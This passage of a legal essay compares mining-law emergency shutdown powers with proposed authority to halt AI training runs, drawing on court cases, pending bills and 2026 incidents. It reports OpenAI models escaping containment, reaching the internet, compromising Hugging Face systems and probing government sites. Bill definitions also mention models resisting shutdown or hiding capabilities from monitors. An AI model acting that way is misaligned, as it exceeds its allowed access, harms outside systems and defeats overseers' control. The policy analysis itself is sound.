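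Citizens' groups objected that OSM could now consult a state for as long as it liked before the ten days began. OSM replied that the Act lets it use any information available and does not require it to rush. OSM probably has the stronger argument when the problem is a badly replanted hillside. The delay is more worrying when a hazard is serious but nobody can yet prove it is imminent.

### The Oak Grove mine

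On March 8, 2024, an explosion destroyed a house above Oak Grove, an underground coal mine in Jefferson County, Alabama. It killed the owner, 74-year-old W. M. Griffice, and seriously injured his grandson. The state fire marshal could not determine the cause. The family is suing the mine's operator, Crimson Oak Grove Resources, and alleges that methane from the mine filled the house. The company denies responsibility, according to WBHM's *Federal regulators say an Alabama coal mine’s plans may violate law*.

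Oak Grove uses longwall mining, in which a machine removes a wide panel of coal and lets the roof collapse behind it. The ground above sinks, and methane can escape through cracks or old wells.

OSMRE's *Federal Inspection P 3232 Crimson Oak Grove Resources LLC* (2024) describes a visit on November 6, 2024, by an OSM inspector, Jeffrey Hosselton, with an engineer and a hydrologist. They found three pipes venting wells at the site of the Griffice house. The company said one well had been under the house, beneath about six inches of dirt, and that investigators had found it with ground-penetrating radar only after the fire. At one pipe, the hydrologist's meter went into warning mode and read 32 percent of methane's lower explosive limit, the lowest concentration in air that can ignite.

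Hosselton did not consider the pipe an immediate hazard because it released the gas outdoors, as intended, and no buildings were near it. The team detected no gas at the two occupied homes or the plugged wells it tested. He concluded that nothing he found that day endangered the public, so he had no basis for an immediate cessation order.

He did find a gap in the mine's approved plan for controlling subsidence, the sinking of the ground. The company had promised to move residents out temporarily if mining could put them in imminent danger, but the plan did not specify who would decide this, on what evidence, or how anyone would monitor the gas. On December 4, four weeks after the inspection, he sent Alabama OSMRE's *Ten-Day Notice*, asking the state to make the company add methane monitoring to its plan, report the results, and look for abandoned wells that could carry gas to the surface.

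The notice did not stop any mining. The Alabama Surface Mining Commission said its reply would be "forthcoming," according to Inside Climate News' *Federal Regulators Say An Alabama Coal Mine’s Plans May Violate Law*.

The decision not to close the mine is consistent with the readings, but the team tested only two occupied homes, on one day, eight months after the explosion. One of them, Clara Riley's, stood above coal that the company did not plan to reach until early 2025. OSM's technical guidance, which Hosselton quoted, recommends testing for gas before mining and throughout the period when the ground is expected to sink. Wells above a mine have vented gas containing more than 30 percent methane within days of the coal's removal. A clean reading in Riley's closet in November was therefore weak evidence about her safety the following spring.

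A stricter inspector could have argued that the Act requires only a reasonable expectation of harm. One house had exploded, nobody knew where all the old wells were, and the machine was moving toward other homes. But the company could have disputed that its mining caused the explosion. According to the company, tests showed that the gas in the well under the Griffice house came from a higher seam than the one it was mining. Another business was extracting gas nearby, and the house had a gas heater and two propane tanks.

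Hosselton wrote that because the monitoring was missing, regulators could not determine whether the mine might cause imminent harm. A mine whose operator collects little data can therefore be harder to close than one whose operator measures hazards carefully, because an inspector needs evidence of danger and often only the operator can gather it.

### Challenges to particular closures

After *Hodel*, operators could still attack a particular order, or the rules on which an inspector had relied.

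In 1983, a Virginia company challenged the Office of Surface Mining's rules for small mines in the same federal district whose ruling the Supreme Court had reversed in *Hodel* two years earlier. The Act then exempted mines of two acres or less. The agency's regulations counted a mine's underground workings, existing roads, and any other mine under common ownership within five miles toward that limit. An owner with two separate mines of one and a half acres each, four miles apart, therefore exceeded it. The court thought these regulations were probably invalid and temporarily barred cessation orders against small mines that complied with Virginia's own law, according to ELR's *Jaward Corp. v. Watt* (1983).

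The case shows that operators could still go to court after *Hodel*. The judge doubted his jurisdiction over a general challenge to nationwide regulations, but held that he could decide whether the order against Jaward denied it due process. He then relied on the Act's provision for temporary relief and found that Jaward met the conditions. Everyone concerned had been heard, Virginia's controls would protect the environment in the meantime, and the company had a reasonable chance of winning. The Act requires a "substantial likelihood" of winning, which sounds harder to show than a reasonable chance.

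*Jaward* has little to do with imminent danger, though, because the parties disputed whether the Act applied to the mine at all. The court did not find that inspectors had been abusing their power. Operators can't use the same argument today, because Congress repealed the two-acre exemption in 1987.

In 1984 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, considered injunctions that barred OSM from issuing cessation orders at certain mines in the state. Trial judges could therefore still stop OSM from using the closure power at particular mines, even though the Supreme Court had upheld it. The Secretary of the Interior had appealed the injunctions, and Virginia had cross-appealed because the trial court had denied its own request for preliminary relief. The Supreme Court agreed that November to review the case. In 1985 the Fourth Circuit made such injunctions harder to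 get when it ruled in *Mullins Coal* that operators must go through the Interior Department first.

### When the owner says there was no emergency

In *Hodel*, Marshall did not have to decide what happens when the owner denies there was an emergency. Outside mining, this question often comes up after a city empties or demolishes a building.

*Catanzaro v. Weiden* (1999) arose after officials in Middletown, New York, demolished two buildings without a prior hearing because a car had crashed into one of them. The Second Circuit drew on *Hodel* and asked what the officials knew when they acted. If they had competent evidence to reasonably believe there was an emergency, skipping the hearing would violate due process only if it was arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. The court did not want judges to decide with hindsight whether the buildings had been about to fall, because that might discourage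 officials from acting quickly to protect people.

The Third Circuit adopted this test in *Elsmere Park Club v. Town of Elsmere* (2008). The Delaware town had condemned an apartment complex after inspectors found mold, and the tenants had to leave. The owner argued that mold was not the kind of danger that justified acting without a hearing. The court ruled for the town because it thought the officials had enough evidence to treat the mold as an emergency, and because the owner could have appealed afterwards but had not.

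This test is generous to officials, who can be wrong about the danger and still win, but they do need evidence. A mine inspector who had measured the seepage through a dam and consulted an engineer would almost certainly pass, even if the dam later proved sound. The inspector who closed Pittston's plant in 1978 and later admitted he had no valid reason might fail, depending on what he had seen on the first day.

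The test is also easier for officials to satisfy than the Interior Department's own review. In that review, a judge can hear new evidence about the dam and overturn the order because the danger was not imminent. In a constitutional case, the same evidence might be irrelevant if the inspector could not have known about it. An operator can therefore prove that its mine should have stayed open and still have no due process claim.

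The Second Circuit's words, "arbitrary" and "abuse of discretion," resemble Marshall's "abuse and arbitrary action" in footnote 46, but they apply to a single decision. An owner who can show that one official acted without evidence does not have to prove a pattern across the agency.

### Orders that withdraw miners

A second regulator, the Labor Department's Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), chose the Oak Grove mine for a special inspection in March 2024, the month of the explosion. The department pointed to an elevated rate of citations and numerous complaints about hazards.

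MSHA's inspectors have their own emergency power, which is older than OSM's. The U.S. Congress' *Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969* (1969) defines an imminent danger as a condition or practice that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" before anyone can abate it. The Surface Mining Act's definition, written eight years later, also depends on whether the harm could come before the danger is abated. The 1969 definition covers harm to people inside the mine but not damage to the environment.

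Under 30 U.S.C. § 817, an inspector who finds such a danger decides how far it extends and orders the operator to remove everyone from that area except a few people, including those needed to fix the problem. The order lasts until an inspector determines that the danger is gone, whereas an immediate cessation order can lapse after 30 days.

The operator has 30 days to apply to an independent commission, which must offer a hearing "forthwith." In the meantime, neither the commission nor a court may grant temporary relief. This rule is much harsher than the Surface Mining Act, which allows such relief. An operator with overwhelming evidence that a tunnel roof is sound must still keep its miners out until the commission rules.

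Congress may have been able to be so strict partly because many of these orders place little burden on the company. Mining Connection's *Surface Mining* describes a recent case in which an inspector issued an imminent danger order to withdraw two contractors who were standing on a roof 20 feet up, wearing safety harnesses that they had not tied to anything. The company had little need for an emergency hearing. But the same section would let an inspector evacuate a whole mine that was filling with gas, and the ban on temporary relief would still apply.

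Congress required more procedure for dangers that are not yet imminent. If existing technology can't fix a condition that may become an imminent danger, the inspector gives the operator a notice. The Secretary of Labor must then investigate and offer a public hearing before ordering anyone out. The Surface Mining Act has no equivalent. At Oak Grove, this kind of procedure might have suited the evidence better than a closure or a letter to the state.

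Inspectors probably withdraw miners from imminent danger far more often than they close mines under the Surface Mining Act. Imminent-danger orders averaged more than 600 a year from 1972 to 1975, based on GAO's count. MSHA's *107(a) Orders Data Set* lists each order since January 2000 with its start and end dates, so researchers could calculate how long withdrawals last. Like OSM's tables, it excludes vacated orders, so researchers can't use it to calculate how often inspectors were wrong.

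MSHA's *By the Numbers FY 1978-2025* gives totals only for the category "elevated enforcement actions." There were 1,777 in fiscal 2025, including 426 at coal mines. If the category includes imminent-danger orders, as seems likely, coal mines received at most 426 of them that year. Even the full 1,777 is small compared with the 87,372 citations and orders that MSHA inspectors issued at 12,568 mines, according to MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance* (2026).

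When an operator contests a withdrawal order, reviewers give the inspector considerable room for judgment. In *Old Ben Coal* (1975), the Seventh Circuit reasoned that miners may die if an inspector hesitates, so it would support the inspector's finding unless there was evidence of an abuse of discretion. The commission has since asked whether the inspector investigated reasonably and whether the facts known or reasonably available at the time supported the order. The Second Circuit later applied a similar test to demolished buildings.

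The commission is stricter about how soon the danger must arise. In *Utah Power & Light* (1991), it required the hazard to be so close that miners had to leave immediately. A danger that could develop during a long repair would not be enough. Under the Surface Mining Act, by contrast, a danger can be imminent even if it is weeks away.

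## Who could lawfully order an AI training run to stop

As of December 2026, no federal official has clear legal authority to order an AI training run to stop. A mine inspector can rely on section 521(a)(2), which *Hodel* upheld. The ruling would not help an official without such a statute, because due process limits how the government uses its powers but does not grant them.

The government has nevertheless forced one developer to withdraw finished models overnight. Members of Congress have also introduced bills that would create a power to halt AI systems, and one of the bills expressly covers development as well as release.

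### The June 2026 directive

On June 2, 2026, the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of powerful new AI models. A developer can let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and a classified benchmark will determine which models the review covers (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models.

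Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order, which arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

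Anthropic had considered Mythos 5 too dangerous for the public and offered it only to selected organizations. Fable 5 was essentially the same model with safeguards added for general use. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter cited national security without giving specifics. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence. It had seen a demonstration of the technique, which turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

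*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also gives the administration's account, which differs from Anthropic's. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work. He said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it used export controls only after the company refused.

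Outsiders could not easily tell who was right. While the models were still offline, Hengesbaugh wrote in *Thought for the week* that the exploit was probably minor but that its severity was hard to judge from outside. Anthropic had to infer the danger and the remedy, both of which a mine inspector's order must specify.

The company negotiated instead of suing. On June 26 the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited set of vetted users, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, did sue over its loss of access. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 would also make it harder for a developer to challenge such an order, because it exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review of federal agencies. The developer could still bring a constitutional claim.

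Sacks's account suggests that Anthropic had some informal warning, but apparently it had no hearing before the order and there was no deadline for holding one afterwards. By contrast, a mine operator who asks for temporary relief must get an answer within about a week.

### How far export controls reach

Commerce had not published the legal basis for its letter when Rozenshtein wrote three days later. He thought the department was probably relying on the Export Administration Regulations, which it enforces under the 2018 Act. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Commerce can also impose a license requirement on a company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter, and had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the June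 directive as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable models available).

This legal basis is hard to apply because most users never receive the model. They send it questions over the internet and get answers, while the model's parameters, also called weights, stay on the developer's servers. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already clearly covered it. The government could answer that some of a model's outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. That argument would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those outputs.

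A training run is even further from the purpose of these rules. A developer that trains a model on its own computers in Texas, with a staff of American citizens and permanent residents, is not exporting anything. If it also employed other foreign nationals, Commerce could bar them from handling the weights. That might slow the run badly, because AI companies depend on foreign researchers, as Rozenshtein points out, and it might also remove the people best able to fix the problem. But the remaining staff could lawfully keep the run going, however dangerous it was.

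The June directive therefore shows that the government can get finished models withdrawn quickly, not that it can stop training. On June 26 OpenAI, another leading developer, limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the "voluntary" review had become compulsory in practice because developers had seen what happened to Anthropic. It has a point, but this pressure concerned when and to whom a company could release a model, not whether it could train one.

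Anthropic was also fighting a separate court case against the defense department, which had designated it a supply-chain risk after the company tried to restrict how the military could use its models. HSF Kramer reported in late June that the litigation was continuing, with decisions likely in late summer or fall. A ruling could clarify how much notice the government must give a company before blacklisting it. But it would be weak authority on halting a training run, because a decision not to buy from a supplier does not stop the supplier's work and seldom depends on an emergency measured in days.

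### State laws

States have gone further than Congress in regulating AI developers, but mainly by requiring more disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 1, 2027, will require incident reports within 72 hours and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

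None of these duties gives anyone the power to halt a run. An auditor might discover that a developer's safeguards were failing, and a state could fine a company that hid an incident. The states have created something like the mining law's inspections and penalties, but without its immediate cessation order.

### The FRONTIER Act

The closest equivalent to the mining power is in section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte's U.S. House bill, drafted in July. The section would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend all or part of a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

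The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Such a risk is imminent if it is "present or impending." Unlike the mining law's definition, this one does not depend on whether harm could be expected before the problem can be fixed.

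The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too imminent for that, the Secretary could issue a provisional order at once and explain in writing why there was no time. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.

Suppose Commerce stops a run on day 0 and the developer asks for a hearing on day 2. The Secretary must decide by day 32, and the provisional order lapses a week later unless a final order has replaced it. If the developer waits until day 10, the decision could come on day 40, and the provisional order lapses on day 45 at the latest. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times with a new finding each time. The developer can ask at any point for the order to be lifted, and the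 Secretary must answer within 14 days.

Developers would have one advantage under the bill that mine operators lack under the Surface Mining Act. At the hearing, the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order and disclose the information behind it, whereas a mine operator must persuade the judge that the order was wrong. But the Secretary would pick the hearing officer, and "adequate evidence" does not sound like a demanding standard.

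The developer would be much worse off in court. No judge could suspend a provisional order or review its factual basis until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a run could be halted for 45 days without any court examining the evidence, which is a long time for a computation that may last only a few months. A second provisional order against the same work would need materially different facts, so the Secretary could not repeat this indefinitely.

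The bill allows a constitutional claim at any time, but only against the section itself or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act. Read literally, this clause preserves facial challenges but may bar the as-applied challenges that *Hodel* left open. A court might well read it more generously to avoid that result.

An order would also cover any model made by modifying the weights of the one it names, so a developer couldn't slightly change a checkpoint and continue training under another name. It would normally extend to new models trained largely on the halted model's outputs. Independent organizations licensed to assess the largest developers would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. Anyone who willfully broke an order could get ten years in prison, and civil penalties could reach $10 million a day.

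However, the bill is unclear about unfinished runs. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than a set amount of computation, apparently 10^26 operations, and that someone has made available or used in commerce. A developer halfway through a run could argue that it did not yet have a frontier model. Commerce would answer that the power expressly covers development, and that a company becomes a frontier developer under the bill once it has "initiated the training" of such a model. Commerce probably has the better reading, but it would be unfortunate to have to argue the point during an emergency.

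The bill would also make Section 8 the only means by which any federal official, including the President, could limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, Commerce could not have used the export rules to issue the June directive if the directive had been based on such a risk. Officials might still use other laws by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

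### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a different bill on July 23, after OpenAI admitted that its models had gone out of control and hacked into a major repository of computer code (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). Lieu wanted the government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down such models.

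The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict a system or shut it down. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had already occurred. Such incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage. They also include cases where nobody has been harmed yet, such as a model that resists a shutdown instruction or hides its capabilities from a monitor. Behavior during structured safety testing does not count.

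This trigger is easier to verify than a prediction, but it could come too late. Congress let mine inspectors act before any harm occurred. With this trigger, the Secretary would have to wait for at least a warning incident, even if experts expected the next stage of training to produce a dangerous model.

The bill would also leave out most training. It covers companies that offer an AI system to outside customers and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and the powers it lists mainly cut off use of a system. It would not easily apply to a new model that nobody outside the company can use. If the Secretary ordered a shutdown, the company would have to preserve the model's weights, which would make it much easier to resume if the order proved mistaken.

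The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal, so the company would not be left waiting for a decision as Mullins Coal was. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. But the order has no expiry date, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

| | Surface Mining Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
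|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | A federal inspector | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| What the official must find | Imminent danger to the public, or significant, imminent environmental harm | A present or impending catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| How long the order lasts | Until abatement, but normally 30 days if OSM holds no hearing | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No stated limit |
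| Fastest answer from the government | Five working days, on temporary relief | 14 days, on a request to lift the order | Five days, on a request to reconsider |
| When a court can suspend the order | After the department refuses temporary relief | After a final order | After a petition to the appeals court |

### Bills that would ban or study dangerous AI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a blunter measure in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence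 Act* (Sanders and Casar), lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people who violate the ban or the pause, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

Congress itself would stop the training runs, so no official would have to find that any particular run was dangerous. The pause would have no fixed end date. *Hodel* is less relevant to a law like this because people are not ordinarily entitled to individual hearings before Congress passes a general rule. A hearing would matter once the new department claimed that one company's system fell under the permanent ban and, as the summary proposes, supervised its destruction.

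That dispute could arise immediately. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the bill would also outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research, so by their description the bill would make it a crime to possess models already in use. That may be what they intend. But "could lead to" does not require superintelligence to be imminent, and people who break the law recklessly would also be criminally liable. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that repeatedly builds better AI. The full bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

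S. 2938, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Secretary of Energy run a testing program for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Congress Docket's summary, the "adverse AI incidents" that concern the senators include loss of control, scheming by a model and threats to critical infrastructure. As introduced, the bill gives the Secretary 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and the program would develop options that could include nationalization. The program would be useful groundwork for a halt power because officials would have test results to cite, but an official who found something alarming would still need Congress to provide the power to stop the run.

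Proposals like these predate the June directive. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill that would create emergency powers over AI. A Senate bill from the same year would have set up an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. Congress has passed none of these bills.

### Whether existing emergency laws are enough

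A president who learned of a dangerous run tomorrow would have to rely on older, more general laws, and courts may be skeptical that those laws allow the government to stop it. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Truman cited an emergency, but no statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had earlier declined to grant that power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court demanded "clear congressional authorization" before an agency could use an old provision of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. The justices reason that Congress rarely grants very large powers through vague or minor provisions.

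An official could reply that stopping one company's run is a much smaller step than reorganizing the power industry. That reply is fair for a single order, but less convincing if the official claims a standing power to halt any frontier developer's runs. The pending bills could also count against the official, as evidence that Congress thinks the power does not yet exist. Courts usually give such evidence little weight, because legislators sometimes propose a law merely to remove doubt.

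Congress has already passed some very broad emergency laws. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency prohibit many dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in 2025 that the Court had never applied its requirement of clear authorization from Congress to national security or foreign policy. But the Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* in February 2026 that the Act does not authorize tariffs, although it lets the president "regulate" imports.

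An order to stop work fits the Act's wording better than a tariff does, because the Act expressly mentions prohibiting things. Its other conditions are harder to meet. At least a substantial part of the threat must come from outside the United States, and foreigners must have an interest in the property. The Act might apply if a rival government had stolen a model and was about to misuse it, but a model that became dangerous in an American company's data center would be a domestic threat.

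The Defense Production Act, which is not limited to foreign threats, lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defense. A lawyer might argue that this includes allocating a data center's computers away from a dangerous training run. Congress wrote the power mainly to get things made for the military, so using it to stop something from being made would stretch the law. A court might still accept that use for a few days if it had credible evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

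A court might never consider these doubts. Anthropic disagreed with the June directive, and Rozenshtein called its factual basis murky, but the company obeyed within hours and never sued. A developer that depends on the government for contracts and export licenses might likewise stop a training run when an official asks, whether or not the official has the power to order it.

Rozenshtein concluded that Congress should set "meaningful standards and a defined process" if the federal government intends to switch models on and off. The Center for American Progress wants to give the executive branch temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic itself supports letting the government block unsafe releases under a statute. These proposals concern models in general or their deployment, so Congress would still have to decide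 whether the power should apply during training.

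## Whether a training run could meet an imminent-danger test

Congress could supply the missing authority by copying section 521(a)(2) of the Surface Mining Act and replacing the mine with a training run. An inspector who found imminent danger to the public would then have to stop the run, or the relevant part of it, at once. Most of the procedure would carry over with little trouble. The finding of imminent danger would be harder to make, because engineers can estimate how long a dam will hold much better than anyone can estimate what a half-trained model will do.

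### Which parts carry over

| Part of the power | At a mine | At a training run | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Any federal inspection, including one that follows a neighbor's complaint | An official examines logs, test results and network records | Only if Congress adds a right to see them |
| Finding | One inspector decides on site and must act | Officials would probably need a technical team | Partly |
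| Harm to outsiders | Physical harm to people outside the permit area, or harm to land, air or water | Harm to people or computer systems outside the developer's control | Yes, once the law draws the boundary |
| Time to harm against time to abatement | How long the dam will hold, against how long the repair will take | How long containment will hold, against how long the fix will take | Yes if harm has begun, poorly if it is a forecast |
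| Partial closure | Only the relevant portion stops | One run stops, or only its access to tools | Yes |
| Protective duties | Pumps keep running, and the inspector can order repairs | Monitoring, security work and clean-up continue | Yes |
| Expiry | 30 days without an informal hearing | The same | Yes |
| Review | Temporary relief, then formal review | The same, with technical help for the judge | Yes, though the evidence may take longer to assemble |

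A training run has no obvious equivalent of a mine's permit area. Its chips may be in several data centers, some rented, and the model may use services that other projects share. Congress could require the developer to list the computers, accounts and network connections that the run may use, and treat everything else as outside the run. A model that damaged only its developer's files would then not meet the test, just as a rock face that threatens only miners does not.

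The mining law's requirement of physical harm would also need changing, because nobody is physically hurt if a model copies a bank's customer records. The provision on environmental harm is a better pattern, since an inspector could ask whether damage to a hospital's computers was appreciable and not immediately reparable. If Congress copied only the provision on danger to people, inspectors could not act on most cyberattacks until someone was likely to be injured.

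A halted training run is safer than a closed mine in one respect, because a model does nothing while no computer is running it, whereas water keeps collecting in an idle pit. Someone still has to guard the saved parameters against theft. Stopping the run does not undo anything the model has already done to other people's computers, so the inspector would also need the power to order a clean-up.

### What stopping a run involves

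OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to be offline. The dates come from a Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was OpenAI's second halt in three months. The company said it would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

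According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI now has a central system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The company designed it to stop output even if the system itself goes down. The system acts on the infrastructure that produces the output, so it works even if researchers have not built a stop into their own programs, according to 日本時事新聞.

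On the September timings, the alert and acknowledgment could take 18 minutes, far longer than those 35 seconds, and someone then has to decide whether to halt the run. If a government official had to hold a hearing first, that decision could take days or weeks. Skipping the hearing therefore helps only if the official learns of the danger quickly.

Halting a model's output also doesn't necessarily stop every kind of training. It does stop reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well, because the model has to produce output to learn. Earlier in training, the computers mostly adjust the model's parameters to fit stored text, and there may be no output to halt. An order would have to specify whether those adjustments must stop too. Stopping them is less urgent, since a model that is only being fitted to text isn't acting on the outside world.

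The company's earlier halt, in the summer, looked more like a partial mine closure, in which an inspector closes only the relevant portion and lets protective work continue. OpenAI first paused the runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one, resuming some under new controls and holding others back. It gave priority to moving safety research into the more secure environments. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

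OpenAI also expects its staff to pause an activity if monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot conclusively rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Doubt counts in favor of stopping, as it does at a mine, where the operator has to persuade the judge that an order was wrong. A regulator could adopt OpenAI's rule with little change.

### What an inspector would need to see

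A mine inspector can look at seepage or measure a crack, but an inspector who visited a data center on September 20 would have seen nothing unusual, because the evidence was in the developer's records. To tell whether harm had begun and how far it could spread, the inspector would have needed the monitor's alert, the network logs showing what the model contacted and sent, and a list of other runs in the same environment. To estimate the time to abatement, the inspector would also have needed to know whether the route out was still open and how long it would take to close.

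Developers could prepare some of this in advance. During its September pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a risk is under control, which other dangerous industries already use. OpenAI admitted that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Even a rough safety case would help an inspector. It would describe how the developer meant to contain the model, much as a mine's permit application describes the drainage, and the inspector could check the logs against it.

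Some outsiders can already see part of the evidence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It compared these staff to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

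The comparison with bank examiners slightly overstates METR's power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can act on the examiner's findings, while METR's staff depend on the company for access and cannot order it to stop anything. If they saw a breach like OpenAI's in September, they could warn the company and perhaps publish their findings. Congress could give evaluators a larger role by requiring them to report imminent danger to the inspector, as the FRONTIER Act would require of its licensed assessors. But that bill allows 72 hours for a report, and the September breach lasted less than three hours.

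The developer also still makes the final decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the companies' written safety policies, found that those policies leave developers discretion at key decision points and that most developers lack independent oversight of safety decisions. The embedded evaluators are newer, and they do more to improve oversight than to limit developers' discretion.

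Outsiders may also notice trouble when an AI's actions affect other systems. In September, Transluce reported that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to break into an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote. Transluce was like the neighbor who reports a leaking dam. Its report would have been a good reason to inspect, but weak grounds for shutting anything down until someone had established whose agents they were.

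### A model that has reached outside systems

An inspector could most easily find imminent danger if a model had already escaped. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them in internal cybersecurity tests and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI was evaluating the models rather than training them, but a model that uses tools during reinforcement learning could do the same.

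Suppose such a model has entered a hospital's network during training and is altering files there. The developer thinks it will take four days to find and close every route the model used. The danger is imminent because the harm has started before the developer can abate it. If the altered files could lead staff to give patients the wrong drugs, it is also a physical danger to people outside the developer's control.

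The inspector can establish all this from records of what the model did, without predicting how it will develop. The order would stop the run and require the developer to help the hospital clean up. Even if the developer had already halted the run, the order would be useful because it would prevent a restart until the routes were closed.

It is less clear how much of the company's work the order should stop. If other runs share the same network, the inspector could reasonably stop those too until the developer has checked them. Runs on separate computers with no connection to the breach can continue, just as the operator can keep loading the coal on the far side of the property.

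### A dangerous model that is contained

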